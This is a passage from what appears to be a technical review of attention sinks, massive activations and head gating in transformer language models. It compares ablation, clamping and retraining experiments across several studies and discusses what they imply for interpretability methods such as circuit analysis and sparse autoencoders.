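| Stated training text | 100 billion tokens | 120 billion tokens |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate with DynamicTanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Change in loss with DynamicTanh | about −0.01 | about +0.25 |

The most important difference is probably the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried four rates for DynamicTanh, and only the lowest, 0.0005, converged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used only lower rates, so they never tested those at which the other group saw divergence.

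The larger loss in the 2-billion-parameter model may therefore be due to DynamicTanh being a worse function, or to a learning rate that was too low, at about a ninth of the comparison model's. A run with RMSNorm at a learning rate of 0.0005 would help to separate these explanations. The low rate did not harm the 7-billion-parameter baseline, whose perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 when the researchers doubled or quadrupled the rate.

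The studies are compatible if normalization mainly stabilizes fast training. A model can then do without it at a low learning rate, but performs much worse without it when the training recipe relies on a high one. Model size and training length could also matter. If the 7-billion-parameter runs really used only 10 billion tokens, instability had much less time to develop.

Neither result settles whether transformers need residual sinks. The 7-billion-parameter study reports only the largest activation, which is little evidence of whether one dimension stayed moderately large on every token. In the other study, outliers shrank to a peak of 73, but the model also lost every other benefit of normalization.

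### Whether the replacements do the same job

The main reply to the by-product view is that successful replacements often keep the outliers' function and change only how the model performs it. The implicit gate that Fu and colleagues derived has the same form with a learned sink as with an ordinary one. Gated attention computes a gate explicitly, and the sandwich and DynamicTanh models kept their sinks. These experiments show that a transformer can do without massive activations, and without sinks if it has another way to reduce a head's output, but they don't show that it can do without any way to reduce it.

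How much removing outliers raises the loss also seems to depend on what replaces them. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues added gated attention to both the DynamicTanh model and its RMSNorm counterpart, the gap in loss between them shrank from about 0.25 to 0.084. Adding a second gate after each DynamicTanh or RMSNorm step reduced it to 0.018. Both models had gates in each case, so the gates' general benefit can't explain the smaller gap. However, the gates also let the DynamicTanh models train at a learning rate of 0.002, four times the earlier rate, which may account for part of the improvement.

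Feed-forward blocks showed a similar pattern. Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1, limits how large a block's output can grow. In the standard model, this cut the peak activation from about 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with both kinds of gate, the sigmoid version's loss was 0.003 lower. Large activations seem to have helped only where the model had no other way to scale its signals.

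The context-length runs are the hardest results to explain with this reply. Those models had no gate or learned sink, yet most of their sinks disappeared and perplexity held steady. If the result also holds at later positions, mixing short and long contexts in training may create the need for heads to switch off. But the heads might still have switched off in another way, such as diagonal attention, which the sink ratio would not detect.

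Ran-Milo's theorem is compatible with both views. The task requires an output of zero, but the sink comes from softmax, which is a design choice.

The retraining results count most strongly against the claim that transformers must depend on a giant constant from one early block. They count less against conditional use of heads, since most of the successful designs keep some means of turning heads down. Giving each head its own gate or learned number also makes the heads less dependent on a shared token. Existing models can still have the original dependence. In Llama 2 7B, hundreds of later heads rely on an early block, so an accurate account of that model has to include the block, even if a model with sandwich normalization would not need one.

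## What a sink contributes: tests that remove or freeze outliers

Retraining can show which outliers a transformer could do without, but not what an existing model uses them for. To test that, researchers change the outliers in a trained model and measure how much worse it performs. The main question is what a head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a sink. If it adds nothing, the sink only serves to turn the head off. If it adds the same vector every time, the sink works like a bias, which a description of each head could include. If it adds something that depends on the text, one component can affect many others through the sink, and the heads become harder to describe separately.

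### How to tell the answers apart

The most direct method is to replace the sink's value vector and leave the attention weights as they are. If $v_s$ is the value of the sink token $s$ and $v_s'$ is its replacement, then, as Fesser and colleagues write it, a head's output at token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta o_i = A_{is}\, W_O\,(v_s' - v_s).$$

A head that gives the sink 90% of its attention passes on 90% of the difference between the sink's original value and its replacement. The choice of replacement therefore affects what we can learn from the test.

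| Replacement for the sink's value | Sink adds nothing | Sink adds a constant | Sink adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The sink's own average over many inputs | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| The sink's value from another input | No harm | No harm | Output shifts towards the other input |
| An ordinary token's value | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Fesser and colleagues checked this reasoning on a small model that had to leave some tokens unchanged and alter others. Tokens that needed no change gave the sink 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. Zeroing the sink's value left the error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.50. The head could therefore transmit whatever value the sink held, but that value was normally close to zero.

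Researchers can also keep the sink's value and take away the attention it receives. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, distinguishes the two kinds of test. It weakens a sink by adding $\log \eta$ to its score, which multiplies its weight by $\eta$ before the weights are renormalized to sum to one. With $\eta = 0.5$, a sink that had 90% of the attention keeps 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and the share of the ordinary tokens rises from 10% to 18%. With $\eta = 0$, their share rises tenfold. Taking attention away from a sink therefore increases the weight on every other token the head attends to, which can do harm even if the sink's value is exactly zero. In Fesser and colleagues' small model, removing the attention raised the error from 0.019 to 0.14.

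### Zero and the mean in LLaMA2

In the best-known comparison of replacement values, from 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the values of massive activations, at most four numbers in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B. They made the change once, in the layer where these activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
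|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text. The accuracies are averages over five sets of multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

Setting massive activations to zero also changes the rest of the vector, because RMSNorm then rescales what remains. In the vector (1000, −800, 1, 3), zeroing the two massive activations makes the last two entries about 400 times as large after normalization. Later heads then lose the constant and also receive token-specific values at magnitudes that never occurred in training, and either change could explain the collapse.

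The collapse alone shows only that later layers depend on something in those positions, which could be a bias, a reference point for a gate, or a channel carrying information. Replacing the few values with a mean did no harm, so the predictions did not depend on how those values varied from text to text. This rules out an information channel, at least for those values.

The mean test fixes the values of massive activations but not their positions. In LLaMA2-7B, some appear on the first period or line break, whose position depends on the text. The attention each head gives these tokens can also vary. A model can therefore use a constant in a way that depends on the text, by controlling which tokens receive it.

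### Clamping whole dimensions in three models

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) applied a harsher test. In each of three models, Li held the three dimensions with the largest massive activations at zero or at their median, on every token and after every layer.

| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped dimensions | 138, 378, 447 | 130, 357, 966 | 788, 1384, 4062 |
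| Attention to the start marker, before | 54.7% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Attention to the start marker, after | 55.0% | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| Loss, before | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Loss, after | 8.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. The sample was only eight sequences, but the differences are very large.

In Llama, the clamp removed the sink and little else from the attention pattern. Average attention from tokens to themselves and to the previous token barely changed, so the freed attention spread thinly over the rest of the text. The entropy of the weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, roughly equivalent to going from attending evenly to 4 tokens to attending evenly to 47. Li also computed a bound on how much repeated application of a head's attention pattern can temporarily enlarge differences between tokens. The bound rose from 1.41 to 7.44, about the level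 of randomly shuffled weights. The sink limits this growth only through where the attention goes, so it can have this effect even if its value is zero.

Removing the massive activations from GPT-2 and Pythia left the sink in place, but the models still failed. Losing the sink could explain the damage in Llama, but not in these two models. One possible explanation is that normalization enlarged the rest of the start marker's vector, so that heads still attending to it received a large value unlike those they normally receive.

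Li does not report results for zero and the median separately. If the median is taken over tokens, the two are probably similar, because most tokens have ordinary values in these dimensions, so the median would also erase the massive activation. That would make Li's median closer to Sun, Chen and colleagues' zero than to their mean.

### Heads that receive nothing and heads that receive something

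The tests on massive activations change the first token's key and value together. Fu and colleagues zeroed only the value, in two Qwen3 models. They zeroed it after each model had stored the prompt's keys and values, so the change probably affected only the tokens processed afterwards.

| Heads in which the value was zeroed | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU |
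|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 75.42 | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| All | 64.10 | 50.27 | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| Only those giving the first token over 75% of their attention | 70.38 | 75.46 | 67.09 | 79.05 |

Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing all heads negligible. This is nearly true of the larger model's average across nine benchmarks. But the smaller model lost 25 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 14 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change.

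The last row is strong evidence for the off switch. In the heads that attend most to the first token, its value contributes nothing that these benchmarks can detect. The damage in the middle row must therefore involve heads that attend to the first token less. Zeroing can't show whether those heads were receiving a constant or information. Some of them may be in the first few layers, before the massive activation appears, where the first token's vector still reflects which word it is. Replacing the value with each head's average would help distinguish these possibilities.

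Fesser and colleagues ran that comparison in vision transformers. Replacing a no-op sink's value with zero, the head's average sink value or a sink value from another image had little effect on the model's final representation of the image. For broadcast sinks, zero did substantial harm, but the average and the value from another image did much less harm than an ordinary token's value. So broadcast sinks do add something, but it is mostly the same for every image. Fesser and colleagues therefore qualify the term "broadcast", which suggests that a sink passes on information about the particular image.

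They also found that one kind of sink can replace the other. Adding explicit gates to a vision transformer reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Under a stricter definition of a sink, no-op sinks were already nearly absent from the original model, but broadcast sinks still increased. Once a model has another way to switch heads off, most of the remaining sinks may act as biases.

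### Weakening a sink and removing it

Partial removal gives a different result from complete removal. Shi and colleagues zeroed some dimensions of the first token's vector before each attention block of Qwen3-4B, starting at the layer where the massive activation emerges. They chose the dimensions with the largest learned RMSNorm weights.

| Share of dimensions set to zero | Average score, change made after fine-tuning | Average score, change in place during fine-tuning |
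|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains are at most half a point on an average of five benchmarks. Shi and colleagues attribute them to a less rigid key on the first token, and conclude that complete removal consistently makes the model worse. Their other benchmarks don't fully support that conclusion. Setting all dimensions to zero without retraining lowered the score on one mathematics test from 43.0 to 38.3, but the GSM8K score stayed about the same. The score on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, rose from 66.2 to 79.8.

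The choice of dimensions also mattered, since random masks and masks of the dimensions with the largest activations did substantial damage. The masks that did little damage may therefore have missed the first token's few massive values. If so, they removed mostly the ordinary part of the vector, which normalization had already made tiny, and the flat scores from 10% to 70% are not surprising.

Setting every dimension to zero gives the first token a key and a value of zero. With a zero key, the token's score is zero for every query, though the token can still receive some attention. The drop to 37.89 could come from losing the key, the value or both, so it does not show that the sink was carrying information.

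### Needed for what?

The right-hand column of the table shows that the model recovered most of the loss when it could adapt to the missing vector. The first token's vector was necessary while the model relied on it, but became much less so after a little more training, with no change in architecture. Similarly, the parts that *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* identifies aren't necessary in every architecture, since other models form sinks without them.

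Tests of necessity can also mislead within a single model. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to find one particular token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of that token's content to every position. Heads in both layers learned to attend strongly to the source token, which suggests that both layers distribute its content. The table shows the error after each intervention.

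| Intervention | In layer 1 | In layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Zero the source token's value | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Remove attention to the source token | 0.59 | 2.27 |
| Use the source token's value from another sequence | 0.10 | 1.95 |

Layer 1 matters more in the zero test, but layer 2 matters more in the swap test in the last row. Replacing the layer 2 value with one from another sequence made the model add that sequence's content, and the error measured against that content fell from 1.91 to 0.23. The same swap in layer 1 reduced the error only to 1.87. The layer 1 value is essential to the computation but carries little of the content that the model distributes. Zeroing it probably destroyed something that layer 2 needed and that was similar in every sequence.

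As with layer 1, setting the massive activations in LLaMA2 to zero ruins the model's performance, but setting them to a typical value is harmless. This is good evidence that other parts of the model depend on a constant, but it is no evidence that those parts exchange information through it.

### Sinks that carry more than a constant

The first token in a language model's input can attend only to itself, so it can carry little information about the rest of the text. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes an attempt to change this in models that process images and text. The method lets the first token attend to the whole input while the model reads it, and leaves the attention rules for every other token unchanged.

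Later sinks have no such limit. A head that attends to a comma, for example, may be reading a summary of the clause before it. Massive activations are a rough guide to whether a sink can hold such a summary. When a period has one, as in LLaMA2-7B, normalization makes its vector almost constant and leaves little room for a summary, while a period without one can hold much more.

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that later sinks serve to "catch, tag, and release" tokens. A sink first attracts the attention of a group of tokens. The head then adds the sink's value to each of them, which marks them with the same tag. The tokens carry the tag through the residual stream, and heads in later layers use it to find the tagged tokens.

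Their theoretical example is a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -s)$ with a large $s$. Take the sequence 4, 7, separator, 2, 6, with $s = 100$. In the first layer, the numbers after the separator give it nearly all their attention, and its value adds 100 to their second entry. The result is

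$$(4, 0),\quad (7, 0),\quad (0, 0),\quad (2, 99),\quad (6, 99).$$

The second layer attends only to tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries, which gives 4. The theorem Zhang and colleagues state shows that a model with particular weights solves the task in this way. It does not exclude other solutions, so it is weaker than their claim to prove that tasks like this one require the mechanism.

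The separator's value is the same in every sequence, so the information lies in which tokens receive it. Replacing the value with its average would leave this mechanism intact, so the mean test in LLaMA2 does not rule out tagging. The table of replacements at the start of this section is incomplete because it covers only what a sink's value contains. To detect tags, researchers could swap the values of two sinks in the same text and see whether later heads confuse the two groups of tokens.

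The evidence from a real model, Phi-3 Medium, is suggestive. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to. Similar clusters appeared in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods of removing half the model's weights. The method that preserved the sinks did better than the others when the prompt contained worked examples, and the gap widened as the number of examples grew from zero to five. They attribute this to tags that keep the examples apart, but the methods differ in much more than their effect on sinks.

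The later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks* (NeurIPS 2025), adds that simple classifiers could read meaningful properties from the tags, such as whether a statement was true. A separate study, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), used attention to sinks to predict when a model would make things up. Its classifier relied most on sinks with long value vectors, which are the ones that add something to the residual stream. In both cases, a classifier's success shows that the information is present but not that the model's later layers use it.

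Zhang and colleagues see no conflict between their tagging account and the others. They suggest that the bias and off-switch explanations describe the first token correctly, and that tagging describes the sinks that appear later and depend on the text. If so, later sinks couple components, since a head in layer 17 may depend on a tag from layer 3. But researchers can trace this coupling from one head to another, as they would any other signal in the residual stream.

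### Consequences for circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders

Su and colleagues say that sinks make models harder to interpret. This matters, for example, in circuit analysis, which looks for the components that perform a particular task. Researchers replace each component's output in turn and keep the components whose replacement harms the task. Which components they keep depends heavily on the replacement value.

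The LLaMA2 experiment shows how the replacement value can change which circuits an outlier seems to belong to, although Sun, Chen and colleagues did not present it that way. They tested LLaMA2-7B on three collections of text and a set of question-answering benchmarks. When they replaced the massive activations with zero, the model failed on all the texts and its accuracy on the questions fell to chance, which would suggest that the activations belong to the circuit for every task. When they used the mean instead, perplexity rose by at most 0.02 and accuracy fell by 0.01 points, which would suggest that the activations belong to none. The early block that writes them is a shared dependency that does not distinguish one task from another, but researchers who use only zero could mistake it for a common core of all the model's abilities.

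Replacing an activation with its mean is also ambiguous, because the mean can be taken over different sets of values. Suppose one dimension is 2,557 on the first of 128 tokens and close to zero on the rest. Its mean on the first token over many texts is still about 2,557, and replacing the first token's value with that mean preserves the sink. Its mean over all the tokens is about 20. Using that value on the first token removes the massive activation, and using it on the other tokens creates a new outlier. The median over all tokens is close to zero. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* averages over tokens, whereas Fesser and colleagues average over sink values, so results from the two tests are not directly comparable.

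Researchers also choose whether to freeze the normalization by keeping the divisor from the original run. If a researcher zeroes the massive activations in (1000, −800, 1, 3) and freezes the divisor, the next block receives (0, 0, 0.0016, 0.0047). If the researcher recomputes the divisor, the block receives (0, 0, 0.63, 1.90). Freezing isolates the loss of the constant, and recomputing adds the effect of rescaling. Running both versions, much as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, shows how much of the damage comes from each. Neither version reproduces a state that the model normally enters, so neither can replace the test that sets the massive activations to a typical value.

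A related problem affects sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction has a clear meaning. Training usually penalizes the squared difference between the original vector and the reconstruction. A sink token with values of 2,557 and −1,507, the averages in LLaMA2-7B, has a squared length of at least 8.8 million. If the 4,096 entries of an ordinary token have a typical size of 0.5, its squared length is about 1,000. In a text of 128 tokens, the sink would account for more than 98% of the total. An autoencoder could reproduce that one constant, miss everything else, and still appear to capture nearly all of the model's activity. The dictionary would also contain a direction that is active in every text, which a careless analyst could list as part of every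 circuit.

Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. In Mixtral-8x7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Excluding tokens with unusually long vectors would catch these. Alternatively, scaling all vectors to the same length before training keeps the sink in the data but stops it from dominating the error.

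## Whether heads switch separately and in response to the input

Sinks can work as off switches, but this supports a modular account only if each head has its own switch and the switch responds to the input. The heads in a layer might instead turn on and off together, or the same few might be active on every input.

### Which gates make sinks unnecessary

If a model stops forming sinks once it has a certain kind of explicit gate, the sinks probably served the same function as that gate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with eight kinds of gate on the attention heads' outputs. Some gates had a separate factor for each channel (each entry of a head's output), some had one for each head, and some had a single factor per token. The gates also differed in what determined the factor.

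| What determines the gate | Separate factor for each | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate (baseline) | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| The token's current vector | channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| The token's current vector | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| The token's current vector | token only | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (same for every input) | channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
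| Nothing (same for every input) | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (same for every input) | neither | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| The token's position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Most sinks disappeared only when each head had its own gate and the gate depended on the token's current vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks act as implicit gates that respond to the input.

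Fixed gates are a useful control because they add nothing to what the model can compute. A head's output matrix can absorb any constant factor $g$:

$$W_O^h\,(g \odot o^h) = \big(W_O^h\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,o^h.$$

Training can permanently silence a standard head by shrinking its output matrix, so the model would not need sinks if they only kept useless heads quiet. Training might not find this simpler solution by itself, but when each head had a fixed gate, so that silencing it only required lowering one number, 41.3% of heads still had sinks.

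A theorem from Súkeník and colleagues fits this result. They proved that, under certain conditions, a head must use a sink if it has to output zero at some tokens and copy an earlier token's content at others. One sufficient condition is that the tokens' vectors all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, which prevents them from averaging to zero. The theorem doesn't cover a head that never copies anything, since that head could output zero without a sink by setting all its values to zero.

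The shared gate tests whether heads need to switch separately. Suppose that at some token, head A should write its full output and head B should write nothing. A shared gate must be 1 to leave A fully on, so B still needs a sink. Separate gates can be 1 for A and 0 for B. With the shared gate, 31.2% of heads had sinks, but only 6.4% did with separate gates, which suggests that heads often need to be on and off at different times.

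A gate based on the token's starting vector, which reflects only the word itself, also left 31.1% of heads with sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues group this gate with the fixed ones because it cannot adapt to context. But it removed about a third of the sinks, so some of the switching may depend only on the current word.

The per-head gates are cleaner evidence for an on-off switch than the per-channel gates. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that a per-channel gate scales each entry of a head's output differently. The gate can therefore change what the head writes as well as how much.

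Qiu, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared gates in their 15-billion-parameter model, though they measured the average share of attention on the first token instead of the share of heads with sinks.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each channel | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Separate for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
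| Shared across heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Applied to values before the head combines them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Separate for each channel, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

Their shared gate still had a separate factor for each channel, but all heads used the same factors. With this gate, the first token kept about two thirds of its attention. The shared gate in the other study likewise left about two thirds of the sinks.

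The gate on the values depends on the token a head attends to, not the token it attends from. So if two tokens attend to the same earlier tokens, the head cannot use this gate to write something at one and nothing at the other. The gate in the last row depended on the input and was separate for each head, but it could not approach zero, and attention to the first token hardly changed. A gate therefore has to be able to approach zero to replace a sink.

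The model with the shared gate achieved almost the same perplexity as the model with separate gates. This is only weak evidence that separate switching has little value, because the shared-gate model kept much of its sink and its heads could still switch separately through that sink.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* treats the shared gate as further evidence that sinks and massive activations are separable, because the gate cut the peak activation by 73% but first-token attention by only 36%. The paper also notes that the model tested was smaller than many now in use.

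An explicit gate doesn't reproduce a sink exactly. The explicit gate depends only on the current token's vector, whereas the sink's implicit gate also depends on the other tokens' keys. In the first layer, the current token's vector contains only the word and perhaps its position, so an explicit gate there could not imitate Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, which responds to the previous token. In later layers, the vector also contains information from earlier tokens.

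### A shared reference point with separate gates

These results are compatible with the evidence for global dependence. The sink's key comes from a shared early block, but each head's own queries determine how strongly that head attends to the sink.

Suppose the sink's score is 5 in two heads. At some token, the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores is 8 in head A and 1 in head B, so their gates are $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$ and $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$. If damage to the early block lowers the sink's score to 0 in both heads, A's gate rises only slightly, to nearly 1, but B's rises to 0.73, so B starts writing when it should be off. One fault can therefore disturb many heads, even though the heads switch separately when the model is intact.

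The gate depends on the other tokens as well as the query. Guo and colleagues appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short passage and measured attention scores in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. The scores for the first token and the period varied much less than the scores for other tokens. In this layer, the sink's score is close to a fixed threshold, and the gate varies mainly with how well the other tokens match the query.

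This may be why GPT-OSS can use one learned number per head instead of a sink token. But sinks received at least 90% of the attention in layer 24, so most of that layer's heads were probably dormant during the test. Guo and colleagues' theory predicts nearly equal sink scores only for tokens on which a head is dormant, and the scores may vary more when the head is active.

### Head collapse

A model with separate, input-dependent gates could still keep most of them open or closed all the time. Fu and colleagues looked for this by averaging each head's gate over all the tokens in a set of texts:

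$$\mathrm{Imp}^{h} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} g_t^{h}.$$

They call this average the head's importance. For ordinary attention, $g_t^h$ is one minus the attention on the first token. They found that a few heads had high importance and many had very low importance in LLaMA-3.1-8B (ordinary attention), GPT-OSS-20B (a learned sink) and Qwen3-Next (explicit gates). The imbalance was greater in larger models.

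They also trained their own models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, and measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of the heads' scores divided by their mean. The imbalance rose during training in all three attention designs and then leveled off. It rose fastest with explicit gates, which fits their hypothesis that collapse requires a working gate, since models with the other designs first have to develop one.

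A head that is rarely needed should have a low average, so unequal averages are compatible with conditional use. A more serious challenge is that in the 2-billion-parameter models, activity within a layer was concentrated in a few heads, and these seemed to be nearly the same across datasets. Fu and colleagues show this comparison only for their own models. Their wider survey of the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families used 500 mathematics problems from GSM8K, so it did not test whether other kinds of text would activate different heads.

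### Removing dormant heads

Fu and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the claim that one can zero more than 25% of heads without losing accuracy because those heads contribute little to any task. One of these papers, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the claim only limited support.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They scored every head on each input and zeroed the heads whose scores fell on the inactive side of a threshold. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

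| Test | Average over 14 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.2% | 5.8–20.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) | 14.5% | 8.0–20.9% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 21.4% | 11.5–28.7% |

These figures come from the scores they introduced. With those scores, the share exceeded 25% in five models on PIQA and in none on the other two tests.

They also chose the heads anew for every input, and contrast this with permanently removing a fixed set. Their results therefore show that a model can answer a given question without some of its heads, but not that it can do without the same heads on every question. We would also expect this result if the model used different heads for different inputs.

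For most models, the best score for identifying removable heads was the length of a head's output, averaged over tokens and divided by the average for its layer. Attention to the first token did much worse, identifying only 4.6% of heads as removable on MMLU, partly because some models have other sinks. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2 uses two sink tokens. A head that attends to a second sink can look active under Fu and colleagues' importance score even if its output is almost zero.

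The two measures also give different results on whether inactivity changes with the dataset. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set thresholds so that each measure would select 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model as inactive. Measured by first-token attention, more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 were inactive on MMLU, and more than half of the heads in layer 3 were inactive on PIQA.

The difference in first-token attention between MMLU and PIQA may reflect prompt length rather than different tasks using different heads. The MMLU prompts were about 3,000 tokens long because they included worked examples, while the PIQA prompts had none. A longer prompt gives each head more tokens to attend to, which can itself change first-token attention. When the researchers identified inactive heads by the norm of each head's output instead, the share of inactive heads in each layer was similar across all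 three datasets. This is closer to the fixed pattern that Fu and colleagues report, although the specific heads that are inactive could still differ between datasets.

### Balancing the load

To counteract head collapse, Fu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda \sum_{l} N_h \left(\frac{\mathrm{std}_h(\mathrm{Imp}^{l,h})}{\mathrm{mean}_h(\mathrm{Imp}^{l,h})}\right)^2.$$

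Here $l$ is the layer, $N_h$ is the number of heads in it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the heads in each layer have the same average gate. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks without and with the penalty.

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Learned sink | Explicit gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 → 40.82 | 40.31 → 41.11 | 40.43 → 41.35 |
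| 1 billion | 42.59 → 43.35 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 42.69 → 43.98 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 → 46.83 | 46.35 → 46.50 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

The smallest gain, 0.15 points, is too small to mean much, but prediction error on held-out text also fell in all nine comparisons, by about 0.1% to 0.7%. In the 2-billion-parameter models, activity became more even, and different datasets activated different heads. The fixed pattern therefore results from ordinary training, not from a limit of the architecture.

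However, the penalty doesn't directly reward selective use. If four heads are each fully open on a different quarter of the tokens and closed on the rest, each has an average gate of 0.25 and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if all four gates stay at 0.25 on every token, even though those heads never switch.

Something like this happened when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the penalty. Nearly all the heads moved to uniformly high averages, which balanced the load without making the heads more selective. The researchers then exempted the most important heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. This version raised average scores in three existing models by 0.5 to 2.5 points on reasoning tests and by 1.3 to 4.7 points on long texts, compared with fine-tuning without a penalty. The change in activity between datasets is more direct evidence that the heads became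 more specialized, since better scores alone don't show this.

### What the averages hide

A head that rarely switches on can have the same importance score as one that is always nearly off. Suppose a head's gate is 1 on 2% of tokens and 0.01 on the rest. Its importance is about 0.03, the same as that of a head whose gate stays at 0.03 on every token, even though only the first head is used conditionally.

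Comparing datasets may not distinguish these heads either. A common trigger, such as an apostrophe or the end of a sentence, may occur about equally often in every dataset. The head's average will then be low everywhere, even if the head responds precisely to each trigger. So although a pattern that changes between datasets is evidence for conditional use, a stable pattern is only weak evidence against it.

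The averages do limit how often a head can be open or closed. A gate lies between 0 and 1, so the share of tokens on which it reaches at least 0.5 cannot exceed twice its average. A head with an importance of 0.03 can be at least half open on no more than 6% of tokens, and a head with an importance of 0.95 can be at least half closed on no more than 10%. Heads with very high scores are therefore on almost all the time, which is evidence against their conditional use. A score near 0.5 is much less informative, since the head could be fully open on half the tokens or half open on all of them.

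Splitting the total variation in a layer's gates shows what is missing:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{Imp}^h\big) + \mathrm{mean}_h\big(\mathrm{Var}_t(g_t^h)\big).$$

The first term measures how much the heads' averages differ, which Fu and colleagues report as head collapse. Conditional use depends on the second term, the variation within each head from token to token. Both terms can be large at once, so collapse and conditional use can coexist.

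Measuring the second term should take little extra computation. Fu and colleagues' method already computes the gate at every token before averaging, mostly from numbers that standard attention software produces anyway, and it added less than 2% to training time. To find out whether heads switch separately, researchers would also need to measure the correlations between different heads' gates, because the second term could be large even if all the gates in a layer rose and fell together.

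The pruning tests could similarly miss a head that matters only at a few tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' best score averages a head's output over the whole prompt, so such a head can score low. They also accept a 1% change in accuracy, so zeroing the head would pass if those tokens determine fewer than 1% of the answers.

Some experiments follow heads from token to token, mostly in small models. The gate depended on the token in Guo and colleagues' one-layer transformer and in Fesser and colleagues' small model, but the researchers had designed tasks that required this.

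The evidence from language models is narrower. Gemma's apostrophe head switches from token to token, but it is a single example. Guo and colleagues found a Llama 2 7B head that is active on code but not on prose. This contradicts a strict version of head collapse, but their test compared kinds of text, not individual tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tracked an OLMo-2 model as three texts grew longer and found that different heads became inactive as the context changed, although each measurement averaged over all the tokens so far.

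Qiu, Wang and colleagues plotted the gate values in their models. With a separate gate for each channel, the values clustered near zero and averaged 0.116, so the gates were mostly closed. But the plot combines values from different heads and tokens, so it would look much the same whether most heads were always off or each head was on only occasionally. The broadest evidence for input-dependent switching therefore still comes from the gate comparisons, in which fixed gates left most sinks in place, while separate gates that could respond to each token removed nearly all of them.

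## Whether functions can be separated in models that have outliers

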